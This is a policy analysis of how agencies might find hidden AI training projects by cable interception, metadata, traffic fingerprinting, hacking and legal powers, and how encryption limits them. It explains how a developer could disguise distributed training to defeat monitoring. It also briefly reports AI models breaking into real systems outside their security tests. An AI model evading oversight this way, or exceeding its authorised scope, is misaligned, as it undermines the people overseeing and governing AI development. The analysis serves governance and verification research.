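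## Intercepting traffic in transit

The American and Chinese powers described so far mostly depend on someone who holds the data handing it over. An agency that copies messages in transit does not need help from the team's cloud company, and does not always need it from the country where the team works.

### From the cable to the analyst

Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents. An agency can intercept this data where a cable comes ashore, at an exchange where networks join, or on the backbone, the high-capacity lines that telecoms companies run between cities. The operator may cooperate, willingly or under a legal order, or the agency may tap the line in secret. A splitter diverts a copy of the light in the fibre to the agency's equipment while the original signal travels on. Satellite links are easier to intercept, because a satellite beams its signal over a wide area and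 anyone in that area with a suitable dish can record it. But satellites carry far less data than cables, and a team in a city with ordinary broadband may never use one.

Agencies cannot keep everything they copy. Their equipment first discards low-value traffic, such as streamed films, then compares the rest with a list of selectors and stores the matches. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, also runs searches that combine several criteria and can find messages from people it has not yet identified. Section 702 does not allow such searches. GCHQ could in principle use them to look for unknown AI projects, but it would still have to separate out the lawful ones.

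Most internet traffic is now encrypted, so filtering equipment on a cable usually cannot search it for a particular email address or phrase. The equipment can still detect the network addresses at both ends, the time, the amount of data and often the name of the website. Parts of one exchange may also take different routes, so a tap on a single cable can miss half of it.

### Mapping a group from metadata

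Analysts use metadata to work outwards from a suspect, which is called contact chaining. They list everyone the suspect communicates with, then everyone those people communicate with. If each person has 200 contacts, the second step can add up to 40,000 people, almost all of them irrelevant. The analysts narrow the list by looking for people who are linked to several of the suspect's contacts, or who connect from the same building at the same hours.

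Traffic metadata can reveal the members of a five-person team without anyone reading a message. It also shows changes well, such as three researchers at different companies beginning to connect from one industrial unit in the same week. It does not show what they are doing there, since a new games studio would fit the same pattern.

Messaging services hide much of who talks to whom from a cable tap. When two colleagues message each other on the same app, each phone connects to the company's servers, so the tap shows that both use a popular service but not that they are talking to each other. The company may know more, but to get that information the agency would again need to rely on compelled disclosure.

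### American and British limits

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, is the main authority for American interception abroad. No court approves the targets. The order defines foreign intelligence to include the capabilities, intentions and activities of foreign organisations and persons, which would cover a privately funded laboratory in Toronto. The laboratory would probably fall outside the known Section 702 certifications. An agency would need at least the Attorney General's approval to target a US citizen working there.

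Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022 after European courts objected to American surveillance, adds limits. Signals intelligence must be necessary for an approved intelligence priority, proportionate to that priority, and in service of one of twelve listed objectives. One objective is to assess foreign organisations that pose a current or potential threat to national security, which could cover a dangerous AI project. The order also forbids agencies from collecting foreign companies' trade secrets to give American firms a competitive advantage. This rule could be hard to apply to AI, since the code that shows a foreign team is dangerous may also be code that its American rivals would want.

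The rules are stricter for bulk collection, meaning collection without selectors. An agency may do it only when targeted collection could not reasonably obtain the information, and only for six purposes, including countering terrorism, espionage, weapons of mass destruction and cyber threats. None explicitly covers AI. The order therefore gives an agency fair grounds to follow a foreign laboratory it already suspects, but weak grounds to store everyone's traffic in the hope of finding an unknown one. The President can add purposes, and can keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

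In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs bulk interception. A minister issues the warrant, and a senior judge called a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. The warrant must serve national security, and its main purpose must be to obtain communications that people outside the British Islands send or receive. It lasts six months unless renewed and lists the purposes for which analysts may examine the material. GCHQ could use such a warrant to select messages from the laboratory in Toronto, but it would need a separate, targeted warrant to read those of a team it knew to be in Manchester.

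The European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings still bind Britain after its departure from the EU, allows bulk interception under conditions. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021) it held that states may intercept in bulk to protect national security if safeguards apply at every stage, from the first copying of data to an analyst's use of it. Britain's earlier law failed that test because ministers approved warrants without any independent check, warrant applications did not describe the kinds of selector that analysts would use, and analysts did not need prior approval for selectors tied to an identifiable person. The 2016 Act fixed the first fault by requiring judges to approve warrants as well. The court also refused to assume that collecting metadata intrudes less than collecting content, so mapping a team's contacts needs safeguards too. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v United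 Kingdom* (2023) it held that people living abroad can complain when Britain intercepts their messages on its own territory, so a researcher in Toronto could challenge GCHQ's interception in Strasbourg.

### What a tap shows of AI training

Even a lawful and well-placed tap may have little to record, although training does produce distinctive traffic. In the standard method, described in *Agora* (2026), several copies of the model each process a different share of the data. After every step, the copies exchange gradients, the corrections each has calculated, and all apply the same update so that they stay identical. Anyone monitoring those connections would see heavy bursts of traffic at regular intervals.

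Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that interception would find a hidden site, mainly because that pulse stays on the internal network. Someone watching from outside sees only dataset downloads, software updates and saved copies of the model being sent out, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider modest and intermittent traffic. Their argument is qualitative, and they do not estimate the size of site at which interception stops working.

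By a rough calculation, training a small model requires little outside traffic. The number of operations needed is about six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) the model reads. A model with 7 billion parameters trained with 10²² operations, the threshold at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues begins to require approval, would read about 240 billion tokens, or roughly 1 terabyte of text. A connection of 1 gigabit per second could download that in a little over two hours. The finished model would be 14 gigabytes.

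The pulse in internal traffic is useful to an inspector who already has access to the site. Baker and colleagues describe taps on the links between servers that would record random samples of what enters and leaves each chip. Links between chips within one server would be much harder to tap, which makes it harder to check an eight-chip project that runs on a single server. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting a known group of chips to an outside connection that is fast enough for a chatbot's answers but too slow for training updates.

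### Training split across distant sites

The pulse of training traffic reaches public networks only if a project splits one training run among several sites. Suppose two sites each hold a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model and store each parameter in 2 bytes. A full exchange then sends 14 gigabytes, or 112 gigabits, in each direction. Dividing 112 gigabits by the time between exchanges gives the average rate in each direction.

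| How often the sites exchange updates | Average rate each way | Data each way per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5 seconds | 22 Gbit/s | 240 terabytes |
| Every 2,500 seconds (about 42 minutes) | 45 Mbit/s | 480 gigabytes |
| Every 2,500 seconds, compressed about 150 times | Under 1 Mbit/s | A few gigabytes |

The example ignores network overhead and the extra traffic when more than two sites take part. It assumes that transfers are spread evenly over time, but the sites may send in bursts. On a 1 Gbit/s line, a 14-gigabyte exchange would take just under two minutes, and the line would then be idle for 40 minutes. The example also assumes that a model trained with rare exchanges turns out as well as one trained with constant exchanges, which depends on the method.

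Training methods that tolerate infrequent exchanges between sites have improved quickly. Each site trains alone for many steps before the sites merge their results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods often cut the number of exchanges by a factor of up to 500, the same factor as between the first and second rows of the table. It cites INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters trained over the internet on volunteers' machines on different continents, which exchanged updates once every 38 minutes.

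*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest published run of this kind. It trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet links, with participants who could join and leave, and the result was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the run at 4.8 × 10²³ operations, enough to need approval under the draft treaty. Participants compressed their updates by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality, which is the basis for the last row of the table.

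Google's figures are consistent with the example. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports simulations of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across two data centres with 5-second steps. Keeping the chips busy 95% of the time took 23 Gbit/s with the standard method and 0.39 Gbit/s with the paper's method. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on machines spread across the United States. According to Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, this run used connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s and finished more than 20 times faster than standard methods would have over the same links.

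Traffic at Google's rates would stand out on a small firm's connection, and 22 Gbit/s would be extraordinary. The middle row of the table, 45 Mbit/s, is harder to judge. It is below the average American upload speed of 57 Mbit/s that Rahman cites, but few households use their full upload speed day and night. At that rate, the sites would send each other 480 gigabytes a day, about what a typical household downloads in a month. An internet provider could notice that, though security cameras and off-site backups also upload continuously. In the compressed case, the sites would send about as much data in a day as a household uses to stream video for an evening.

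The newer methods also remove the bursts. Google's researchers divided the model into 24 pieces and exchanged one at each step, because sending everything at once needs a much faster connection. An interceptor looking for a pulse every 42 minutes would instead see a low, steady flow. Rahman judges that monitoring internet traffic would probably fail against a determined developer, because ordinary connections carry enough data for distributed training and the developer could disguise the pattern.

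Interception should work better once an agency has found one of the sites. If a suspect's workshop exchanges data with the same distant address every day for a month, the agency would naturally look there next for a second site. Kryś and colleagues think data volumes and network addresses might also expose a run divided among several cloud providers, but only if the providers share what they see.

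### What patterns in encrypted traffic reveal

Encryption hides the words of a message, but it usually leaves the size and timing of each packet of data visible. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used this to guess what people were asking chatbots. Most chatbots send a reply piece by piece as the model produces it, so the packet sizes and the gaps between packets reflect the reply.

Two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question asking whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained programs to pick out the money-laundering conversations and tested them on wordings the programs had not seen. On a measure that combines the share of target conversations a program finds with the share of its alarms that are correct,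 the best program scored above 98% for 17 of the 28 models. Scores were lower for Google's and Amazon's models, between 71% and 84%.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that, for 17 models, a program could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. This estimate extrapolates from a small sample. A program that raised no false alarms on all 11,716 background questions could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1 in 4,000. At that rate, an agency would get more than ten false alarms for each correct alarm.

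McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences: adding random text to each piece of a reply, sending several pieces together, and inserting fake packets. On a model for which the defences worked poorly, each lowered the score by only 3.5 to 4.8 points. They still think that random text, which OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted, probably makes the present form of the attack impractical. *NetEcho* (2025) is less reassuring. It tested defences in seven settings and reports recovering both users' questions and chatbots' answers, with an average success rate of 95%. A language model reconstructs the conversation from the traffic and refines its guesses. An analyst would have to treat the result as a lead, because a language model can write a fluent conversation even when its guess is wrong.

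Nobody has shown that such programs can recognise a conversation about a secret AI project. A program could probably learn to flag questions about training models, but most of what it flagged would be lawful work, as with the AI companies' own classifiers.

The closest work on training concerns federated learning, in which devices train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a server. In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) connected a laptop, a MacBook and a small Nvidia computer to a server over Wi-Fi and recorded the encrypted traffic in windows of about five minutes. Their program tried to tell apart two families of model, one typically used for images and the other for sequences such as sensor readings. Its score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was over 98% when all the traffic came from familiar model types and up to 91% when unfamiliar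 types were mixed in. An earlier test by Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, reached 100% with one method, but used a single computer and only 23 test recordings.

Finding a hidden project from traffic on a backbone cable would be much harder than what these results demonstrate. The observer in *FLARE* sat at the Wi-Fi access point, could identify each device, and only had to work out which model a device was training. An agency would first have to discover that anyone was training at all. The models were also tiny by the standards of language models. Rahman still considers detecting distributed training from its traffic an open research problem.

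An interceptor can probably also learn less from training traffic than from chatbot traffic. A chatbot's packets vary with the words it is sending, but the size of a training update depends on the number of parameters and how the sites store and compress them, and hardly at all on what the model is learning. An interceptor who saw 14 gigabytes pass between two sites at regular intervals might infer a model of about 7 billion parameters, but the traffic would look much the same whether the model was learning to translate Portuguese or to attack power grids.

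## Entering networks and privately owned machines

To find out what a team is training its model to do, an agency usually has to read the team's files, such as its code, experiment notes and training data. If the team rents chips, a cloud company holds copies of some of these files. If the team uses machines that it owns and houses itself, the agency has to get into them.

### Why orders to providers stop working

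Section 702 directives and warrants for stored data go to a company that holds the customer's files, but no outside company holds the files of a team that works on its own machines. The team's internet provider carries its traffic but does not store its code, and the dealer who sold the server has only a record of the sale. A grand jury could subpoena the team itself, and a team organized as a company, unlike an individual, could not refuse on the ground that its records would incriminate it. But the subpoena would alert the team, which might then wipe its disks.

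Few teams keep everything in-house. A group may train on its own eight chips and still use a commercial email service, a code-hosting site and an AI company's assistant. Investigators would normally start with those companies. If a team uses no outside services, an agency can secretly enter its network, go in through a supplier or administrator who already has access, gain physical access to the machines, or search the premises openly with a warrant.

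### How an agency enters a network

Intrusions tend to follow the same broad stages, whoever carries them out. The operators first study who works at the target and what equipment it uses. They then get in, often by deceiving someone or exploiting a flaw in software that faces the internet. The first computer they reach seldom holds what they want, so they look for a route to the one that does. Finally, they copy files out, and they may leave a hidden program so they can return.

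A five-person AI team probably has no security staff, and one researcher may hold the passwords to everything, which makes its network easier to break into than a large company's. Tricking someone into giving access is harder, because there are fewer people to target and they know one another well enough to question an odd message. Once inside, the agency needs to copy very little, since the notes and code that explain a model's purpose might fit in a few megabytes.

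An intruder who compromises a supplier can reach many of its customers at once. In 2020 security researchers discovered that intruders had hidden a program in an update from SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software. About 18,000 customers installed the update. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and estimated that the intruders went on to break into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. An agency that used this method to reach one AI laboratory could also put its program on the machines of thousands of uninvolved customers.

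An agency could also tamper with on-premises machines before they reach the team. A 2010 NSA document, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes staff intercepting shipments of network equipment to foreign targets, installing backdoors and sending the packages on. This would work only if the agency knew about an order before delivery, so it depends on the same purchase records as the search for suspects.

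### Machines cut off from the internet

Some organisations keep their most sensitive computers off the internet, a precaution called an air gap. An intruder cannot reach such a machine remotely, so a person or device has to carry something across the gap.

Stuxnet, the best-known case, is a program that reached the control systems of Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, which had no internet connection. Security researchers found it in 2010. It could spread on removable drives. The security company Symantec traced the early infections to five organisations in Iran, which later research identified as firms linked to the industry, so the attackers probably relied on contractors to bring it in. Stuxnet changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings, and outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 of them. Journalists have attributed it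 to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment and four previously unknown flaws in Windows, any one of which would have been valuable to an intelligence agency. They could not easily correct the program once it was inside. It also spread well beyond Natanz, which led to its discovery, and had reached about 100,000 computers by September 2010.

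Spying across an air gap is harder than sabotage in one respect, because the information has to come back out. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky described a 2008 program it named Fanny, which used removable drives to carry information out of disconnected networks. This method is slow and depends on somebody moving the drives.

An air gap is much easier for a small AI team to set up than it was for an enrichment plant. The team has to disconnect one server from the network and carry its data over by hand, and the terabyte of text that a small model might need fits on a single portable drive. The researchers lose access to AI assistants that run on a company's servers, although they could run a downloadable model on their own chips. An agency would then need something like a small Stuxnet operation against five people, which is hard to justify unless it already has strong evidence about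 them.

A government can avoid the problem in its own country by sending police with a search warrant. The hardest case is a disconnected laboratory in a country that will not cooperate, where an agency would probably do better to recruit somebody with access to the building.

### Which law applies

The legal authority depends mainly on where the machines are and whether the team has a foreign sponsor.

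| Situation | Authority | Who approves | What the agency must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign team outside the United States | Executive Order 12333 | Executive officials | The work serves an approved intelligence priority |
| Team in the United States working for a foreign power | Title I of FISA, or its matching rules for secret physical searches | A surveillance court judge | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent |
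| Team at a known US address | Ordinary search warrant | Usually a judge in that district | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime |
| Team that hides its location by technical means | Remote-search warrant under Rule 41 | A judge in any district where part of the crime may have happened | The same, plus the concealment |
| Team in Britain | Targeted equipment interference warrant | For the intelligence agencies, a minister and a Judicial Commissioner | Necessity and proportionality, for national security or serious crime, among other grounds |

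Executive Order 12333 gives US agencies the most freedom, though the limits on signals intelligence that President Biden added in 2022 still apply. Inside the United States, an agency needs a judge's approval to enter a computer. If the target is a private American team, the agency also faces the problem that no federal law makes training a model a crime.

Until December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally let a judge approve searches only within the judge's own district, which made little sense for a computer whose location nobody knew. The amended rule lets a judge authorise remote access outside the district if the user has concealed the computer's location through technology. It also covers some investigations of hacked computers spread over five or more districts, but this provision would seldom help against an AI team. Agents still need probable cause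 and must make reasonable efforts to give the searched person a copy of the warrant, although a judge may let them delay giving it.

One warrant can cover many computers. In 2015 the FBI took over a child abuse website called Playpen and, under a single warrant, sent a program to visitors' machines to learn their real internet addresses. The program reached more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. Several courts held that the judge had exceeded the old version of Rule 41. The FBI had probable cause because people had to log in to a site devoted to illegal images, but visiting a site that hosts AI models gives no such grounds.

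In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 calls hacking "equipment interference". GCHQ normally needs a warrant to hack a computer, even one abroad, if any of the hacking takes place in the British Islands. A targeted warrant can cover a group of people who carry on a particular activity, so a minister might describe the targets as everyone engaged in a certain kind of AI training. The warrant would still have to name or describe as many of them as reasonably practicable, and a Judicial Commissioner would review whether it was necessary and proportionate. Police forces can get targeted warrants too, and the National Crime Agency used one to obtain messages from encrypted phones in 2020.

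The Act also allows bulk equipment interference, whose main purpose must be to obtain information about people outside the British Islands. Only the intelligence agencies can use it, and only when national security is among the reasons. The power is the clearest statutory basis in either country for entering many foreign networks to look for an unknown project. Unlike bulk collection under the American rules, it is not limited to a short list of subjects, so it could cover AI if the minister and the commissioner accepted that the threat was serious enough.

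### What international law leaves open

No treaty generally prohibits spying in peacetime. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of legal experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations, concluded that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself but that the method used might be.

Governments disagree on whether entering a computer in another country violates that country's sovereignty. In 2018 Britain's Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, said he was not persuaded that a specific rule on sovereignty forbids cyber operations that fall short of unlawful intervention in a state's affairs. France took a much stricter position in 2019. The African Union's 2024 common position treats any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another state's territory as unlawful. On that view, an American agency would break international law by copying one file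 from an AI laboratory in Nairobi, though Wright's view would probably allow it.

An agency's legal position is weaker when it sends an agent abroad. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that a state violates sovereignty if its agents enter another country without consent and spy on computers there. An agency often has no other way into an air-gapped machine, so its legal case is weakest for the targets that are technically hardest to reach.

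A treaty that permits cyber collection, such as the draft by Scher and colleagues, could settle whether hacking is lawful between its members. The draft borrows language from the 1972 missile treaty, which allowed only means of verification consistent with generally recognised principles of international law. If negotiators kept that condition, they would need to state explicitly that hacking satisfies it. States outside the treaty would still not have consented to being hacked.

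### Known and alleged operations

No public case shows an intelligence agency entering the network of a small hidden AI project, but there is evidence, of varying strength, of operations against technology companies and AI researchers.

The evidence is strongest for the NSA's entry into Huawei, because it comes from the agency's own files, which the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked. Sanger and Perlroth (2014) reported in *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* that the NSA got into the servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, monitored senior executives' communications and obtained information about how the company's equipment worked. According to German reporting that Lawfare quotes, the agency also reached the email archive and the secret source code of some products. Staff email passed through one central office, so a single point of access gave the NSA much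 of the company's email.

One aim of the operation, code-named Shotgiant, was to find out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese army. An agency would ask the same about a foreign AI laboratory that claimed to be private, and proof of state control could bring the laboratory under Section 702's certifications or Title I. The NSA also wanted to learn how to exploit Huawei's products to enter the networks of customers in other countries. The Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden documents reveal NSA infiltrated servers of Chinese telecom giant* also covered the files. According to accounts at the time, the agency copied a client list and had collected more data than it could use. The case shows that the NSA could get into a guarded network, but it offers little evidence about finding a small one, because Huawei was a huge company with a well-known address.

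Phishing uses deceptive messages to trick people into opening something harmful. The evidence is better on what happened in these attacks than on who was behind them. In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint reported emails to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. The sender asked for help with an AI tool and attached a file containing a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. Proofpoint noted that Chinese-speaking hackers had used earlier versions of the program, but did not firmly attribute the campaign to a government. That October, OpenAI said that a suspected China-based group had sent similar emails to its staff, and that its security systems had stopped the ones sent to company accounts. Anyone planning to spy on a small team would also have only a few people to target.

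China's accusation about its National Time Service Center, which sets the country's standard time, is much harder to assess. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had stolen data from staff members' phones in 2022 through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service. It said the agency had then used 42 kinds of cyber weapon against the centre's internal networks, and had tried to reach a key timing system in 2023 and 2024. *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (Associated Press, 2025) noted that the ministry said it had evidence but did not include it in the announcement. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that the Chinese foreign ministry complained in August 2026 that Washington had never responded. Washington's silence proves little, since intelligence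 agencies rarely comment on such claims. The accusation is plausible, because the files on Huawei show the NSA doing comparable things, but it comes from a rival government with an interest in making it.

Chinese police had made a similar claim that April, which deserves the same caution. They named three alleged NSA agents and listed Huawei among the targets, as Chen, Master and Lee reported in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*.

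### What AI does to the cost

Agencies reserve hacking for important targets partly because skilled operators have always been scarce. AI models can now do much of the work. In April 2026, a model became the first to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had taken over a much better protected simulated network, called Zero Energy, without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

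Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier test networks contained a deliberate weakness for the models to find, but this one did not. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
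| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two successful models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its test networks before.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's use for hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute's test networks also generally start with the attacker already having some access, according to an earlier article by the AI Security Institute, so the $168 may not include the cost of first getting in.

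Most of these conditions matter less when the target is a small AI team. An intelligence agency could probably arrange to use a model without the safeguards, as the institute did. A five-person laboratory probably has nobody watching its network at night, and the network is probably less carefully built than Zero Energy. The missing first entry matters more, because a team with one internet connection and few visible services offers few ways in.

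The test therefore suggests that an agency could now afford to break into a small laboratory it already suspects. It does not show that the agency could search thousands of them. At $168 each, 10,000 intrusions would cost about $1.7 million, a small sum for a large agency. But the agency would first need a list of networks to enter, and the model cannot supply one if the hidden project has no website, company name or known members. Officials would also have to justify each entry under the law.

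The risk of exposure would also grow with the number of intrusions. If one in a hundred came to light, a search of that size would produce a hundred scandals. AI models can also break into the wrong systems. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. An agency that ran thousands of intrusions at once would need a reliable way to prevent such mistakes, or it might hack companies that no official had approved as targets.

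Defenders can use the same tools. Staff at the AI Security Institute spent two weeks using AI models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of their research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. A hidden AI team would be better placed than most small firms to do this, since its members know how to use such models and have a strong reason to protect their systems.

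Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to help attackers more than defenders overall. Dave Chismon, one of its senior technical officials, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Since then, the evidence has come mostly from careless targets. In November the centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Well-protected systems still hold up better. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the earlier of the two successful models on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, against 17%. Neither model solved any in the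 top category.

If this pattern holds, cheap intrusion will give access to ordinary start-ups that neglect their security much sooner than to the few teams that are deliberately hiding. A disconnected server would remain out of reach, because a model needs a network link to attack it.

Cheaper hacking might now let some states with weak intelligence services check compliance with an AI agreement themselves, instead of relying on stronger states as Baker and colleagues expected. Criminals will also benefit from cheaper hacking, and the spying itself could help them. In tests by RAND, one AI model used the progress another model had made in the same system, which saved time and money (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). An agency that left a way into a laboratory building a dangerous model could make it easier for somebody else to steal that model.

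### Whether such spying is theft of trade secrets

An agency that enters a foreign AI laboratory's computers to judge whether its work is dangerous will copy files that a competitor would also want, so the laboratory's government is likely to call the operation commercial espionage.

Under American rules, whether an agency may take trade secrets depends on its purpose. President Biden's 2022 order bans collecting them to give American firms an advantage, but allows it to protect the national security of the United States, its allies or its partners. Under an earlier directive with the same rule, looking for breaches of sanctions, or for a government's influence over a company, did not count as seeking such an advantage. On this reasoning, an agency could lawfully copy a laboratory's training code to see what the model was for, but could not pass it to an American AI company.

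Critics have long doubted that this distinction means much. The law professor Jack Goldsmith, a former senior Justice Department official, wrote that the Huawei reports made American denials of stealing intellectual property for US firms look like "self-serving hairsplitting" (quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA Hacks Huawei*, 2014). The original New York Times report, excerpted in Boing Boing's *NSA hacked Huawei, totally penetrated its networks and systems, stole its sourcecode*, described the American practice as a form of corporate espionage "with a different set of goals". A White House spokeswoman said at the time that the government did not give the intelligence it collected to US companies to make them more competitive, a claim outsiders cannot check.

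AI makes it harder to separate spying for national security from spying to help domestic companies. American officials treat the country's lead in AI as a matter of national security, so an official could argue that helping American AI companies protects the nation. The agencies also work closely with a few of these companies, and someone who has read a rival's training methods in secret files will still know them after moving to a private laboratory. An agency could reduce the problem by copying only the notes and logs that show a model's purpose, not the model itself, and by barring analysts from sharing technical details. But a foreign government would have to trust the agency to follow these internal rules.

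In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese AI companies of copying leading American systems through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). A Chinese laboratory that found the NSA in its servers could reply that the United States had taken its code directly.

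In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its own companies a commercial advantage. The agreement does not rule out spying on national security grounds, and it does not settle how to treat a secret AI training method that is both a trade secret and a security threat.

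## Reading encrypted messages and encrypted computation

An agency that taps a cable or serves an order on a cloud company may receive only encrypted data. Whether it can read the data depends mostly on who holds the keys. A small AI team probably uses several kinds of encryption in a single day, each with a different key holder.

### Four kinds of encryption

Encryption in transit stops someone who taps a cable from reading most internet traffic. The company that receives the data decrypts it, so an agency can still obtain the content with a warrant or a Section 702 directive. An agency could also store the encrypted traffic in the hope of breaking it later with a quantum computer, but many services have already switched to encryption designed to resist that.

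With end-to-end encryption, only the users hold the keys, so the company has little to hand over. When a US grand jury subpoenaed the messaging app Signal in October, the company could supply only the time the account was created and the date it last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Other apps keep more, such as contacts or network addresses.

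Backups can undo this protection, because a phone may copy its messages to a cloud account. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), by the anoni.net community, explains that Apple by default holds the keys to its customers' iCloud data. With the optional Advanced Data Protection setting, only the customer's devices hold the keys to backups, photos and notes, but Apple still holds the keys to iCloud email, contacts and calendars.

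A cloud customer can also encrypt files before uploading them and keep the key. Despite the name, a "customer-managed" key is often stored in the provider's key service, where a legal order might reach it. Even if the key is kept elsewhere, encryption protects only stored files. Chips cannot train a model on encrypted data, so during a run on an ordinary rented server the files are held decrypted in the memory of a machine that the provider controls.

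Investigators can demand the key from the team. In Britain, a person who defies such a demand can go to prison for up to two years, or five in a national security case. American courts disagree on whether the right against self-incrimination protects a suspect who refuses to unlock a device. In both countries, the team learns from the demand that somebody is investigating it.

Confidential computing is meant to protect data during processing as well, even from the company that runs the server.

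| Encryption | Order to the provider | Wiretap | Hacked device of a team member | Metadata that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In transit | Content and account records | Scrambled traffic | Whatever the member can read | Network addresses, times, volumes, often the website's name |
| End-to-end encrypted messages | Account records, plus any readable backups | Scrambled traffic | The messages themselves | Account dates and last connection, sometimes contacts |
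| Stored files, customer holds the keys | Scrambled files | Scrambled uploads | Open files and often the keys | File sizes, upload times, logins, billing details |
| Confidential computing | Scrambled disks and memory, unless the provider defeats the protection | Scrambled traffic | Whatever the member sees after logging in | Chips rented, hours, power use, traffic volumes |

A hacked laptop bypasses all four, because someone on the team has to be able to read the work. The metadata can also reveal more than it seems to, as with chatbot traffic.

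### How confidential computing works on AI chips

In confidential computing on an AI server, the customer's work runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the main processor encrypts with a key that the provider's staff and software never have access to. Nvidia extended this protection to its AI chips with the H100.

Nvidia keeps much of the design of its GPU confidential computing secret, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together from patents and experiments on an H100. When the chip starts, it checks that its internal software carries Nvidia's signature. The chip and the customer's virtual machine then agree on a secret, from which they derive separate keys for the different kinds of data that pass between them. A firewall stops the rest of the server from reaching a protected region of the chip's memory.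 The chip can also produce an attestation, a report on its hardware and software signed with a key that traces back to one burned in at the factory. A careful customer checks this report before sending the model and data.

Data in the chip's memory is probably not encrypted, though sources disagree. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that Nvidia restricts access to this memory but does not encrypt it, because encryption would slow down every calculation. Gu and colleagues also say that the data must be readable there. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the data stays encrypted, but they measured speed and took the security for granted. Reading the memory directly would mean opening the chip's packaging, which would probably destroy the chip.

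Confidential computing used to be a poor fit for small projects, because the server that Gu and colleagues tested supported it on only one H100 at a time. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, tested eight newer B200 chips together. Confidential computing slowed the running of a finished model by 1–3% when they had configured the software well. It slowed training by 10–13%, because the chips must encrypt the data they constantly exchange. A 30-day training run would take three or four days longer, which a secretive team could easily accept.

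The provider still has its billing and traffic records. Gu and colleagues also found that some labels on the commands sent to the chip remain readable, and that an operator could often infer the command type from them. Confidential mode did not increase energy use in Asad and Grunseid's tests, so a provider could probably still recognise training from its power draw.

### What an operator with access to the machine can do

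Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that secure enclaves separate the company that runs a chip from the customer who controls the data. The operator is therefore one of the main parties an enclave has to keep out. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups showed that an operator with physical access to the server may be able to get in.

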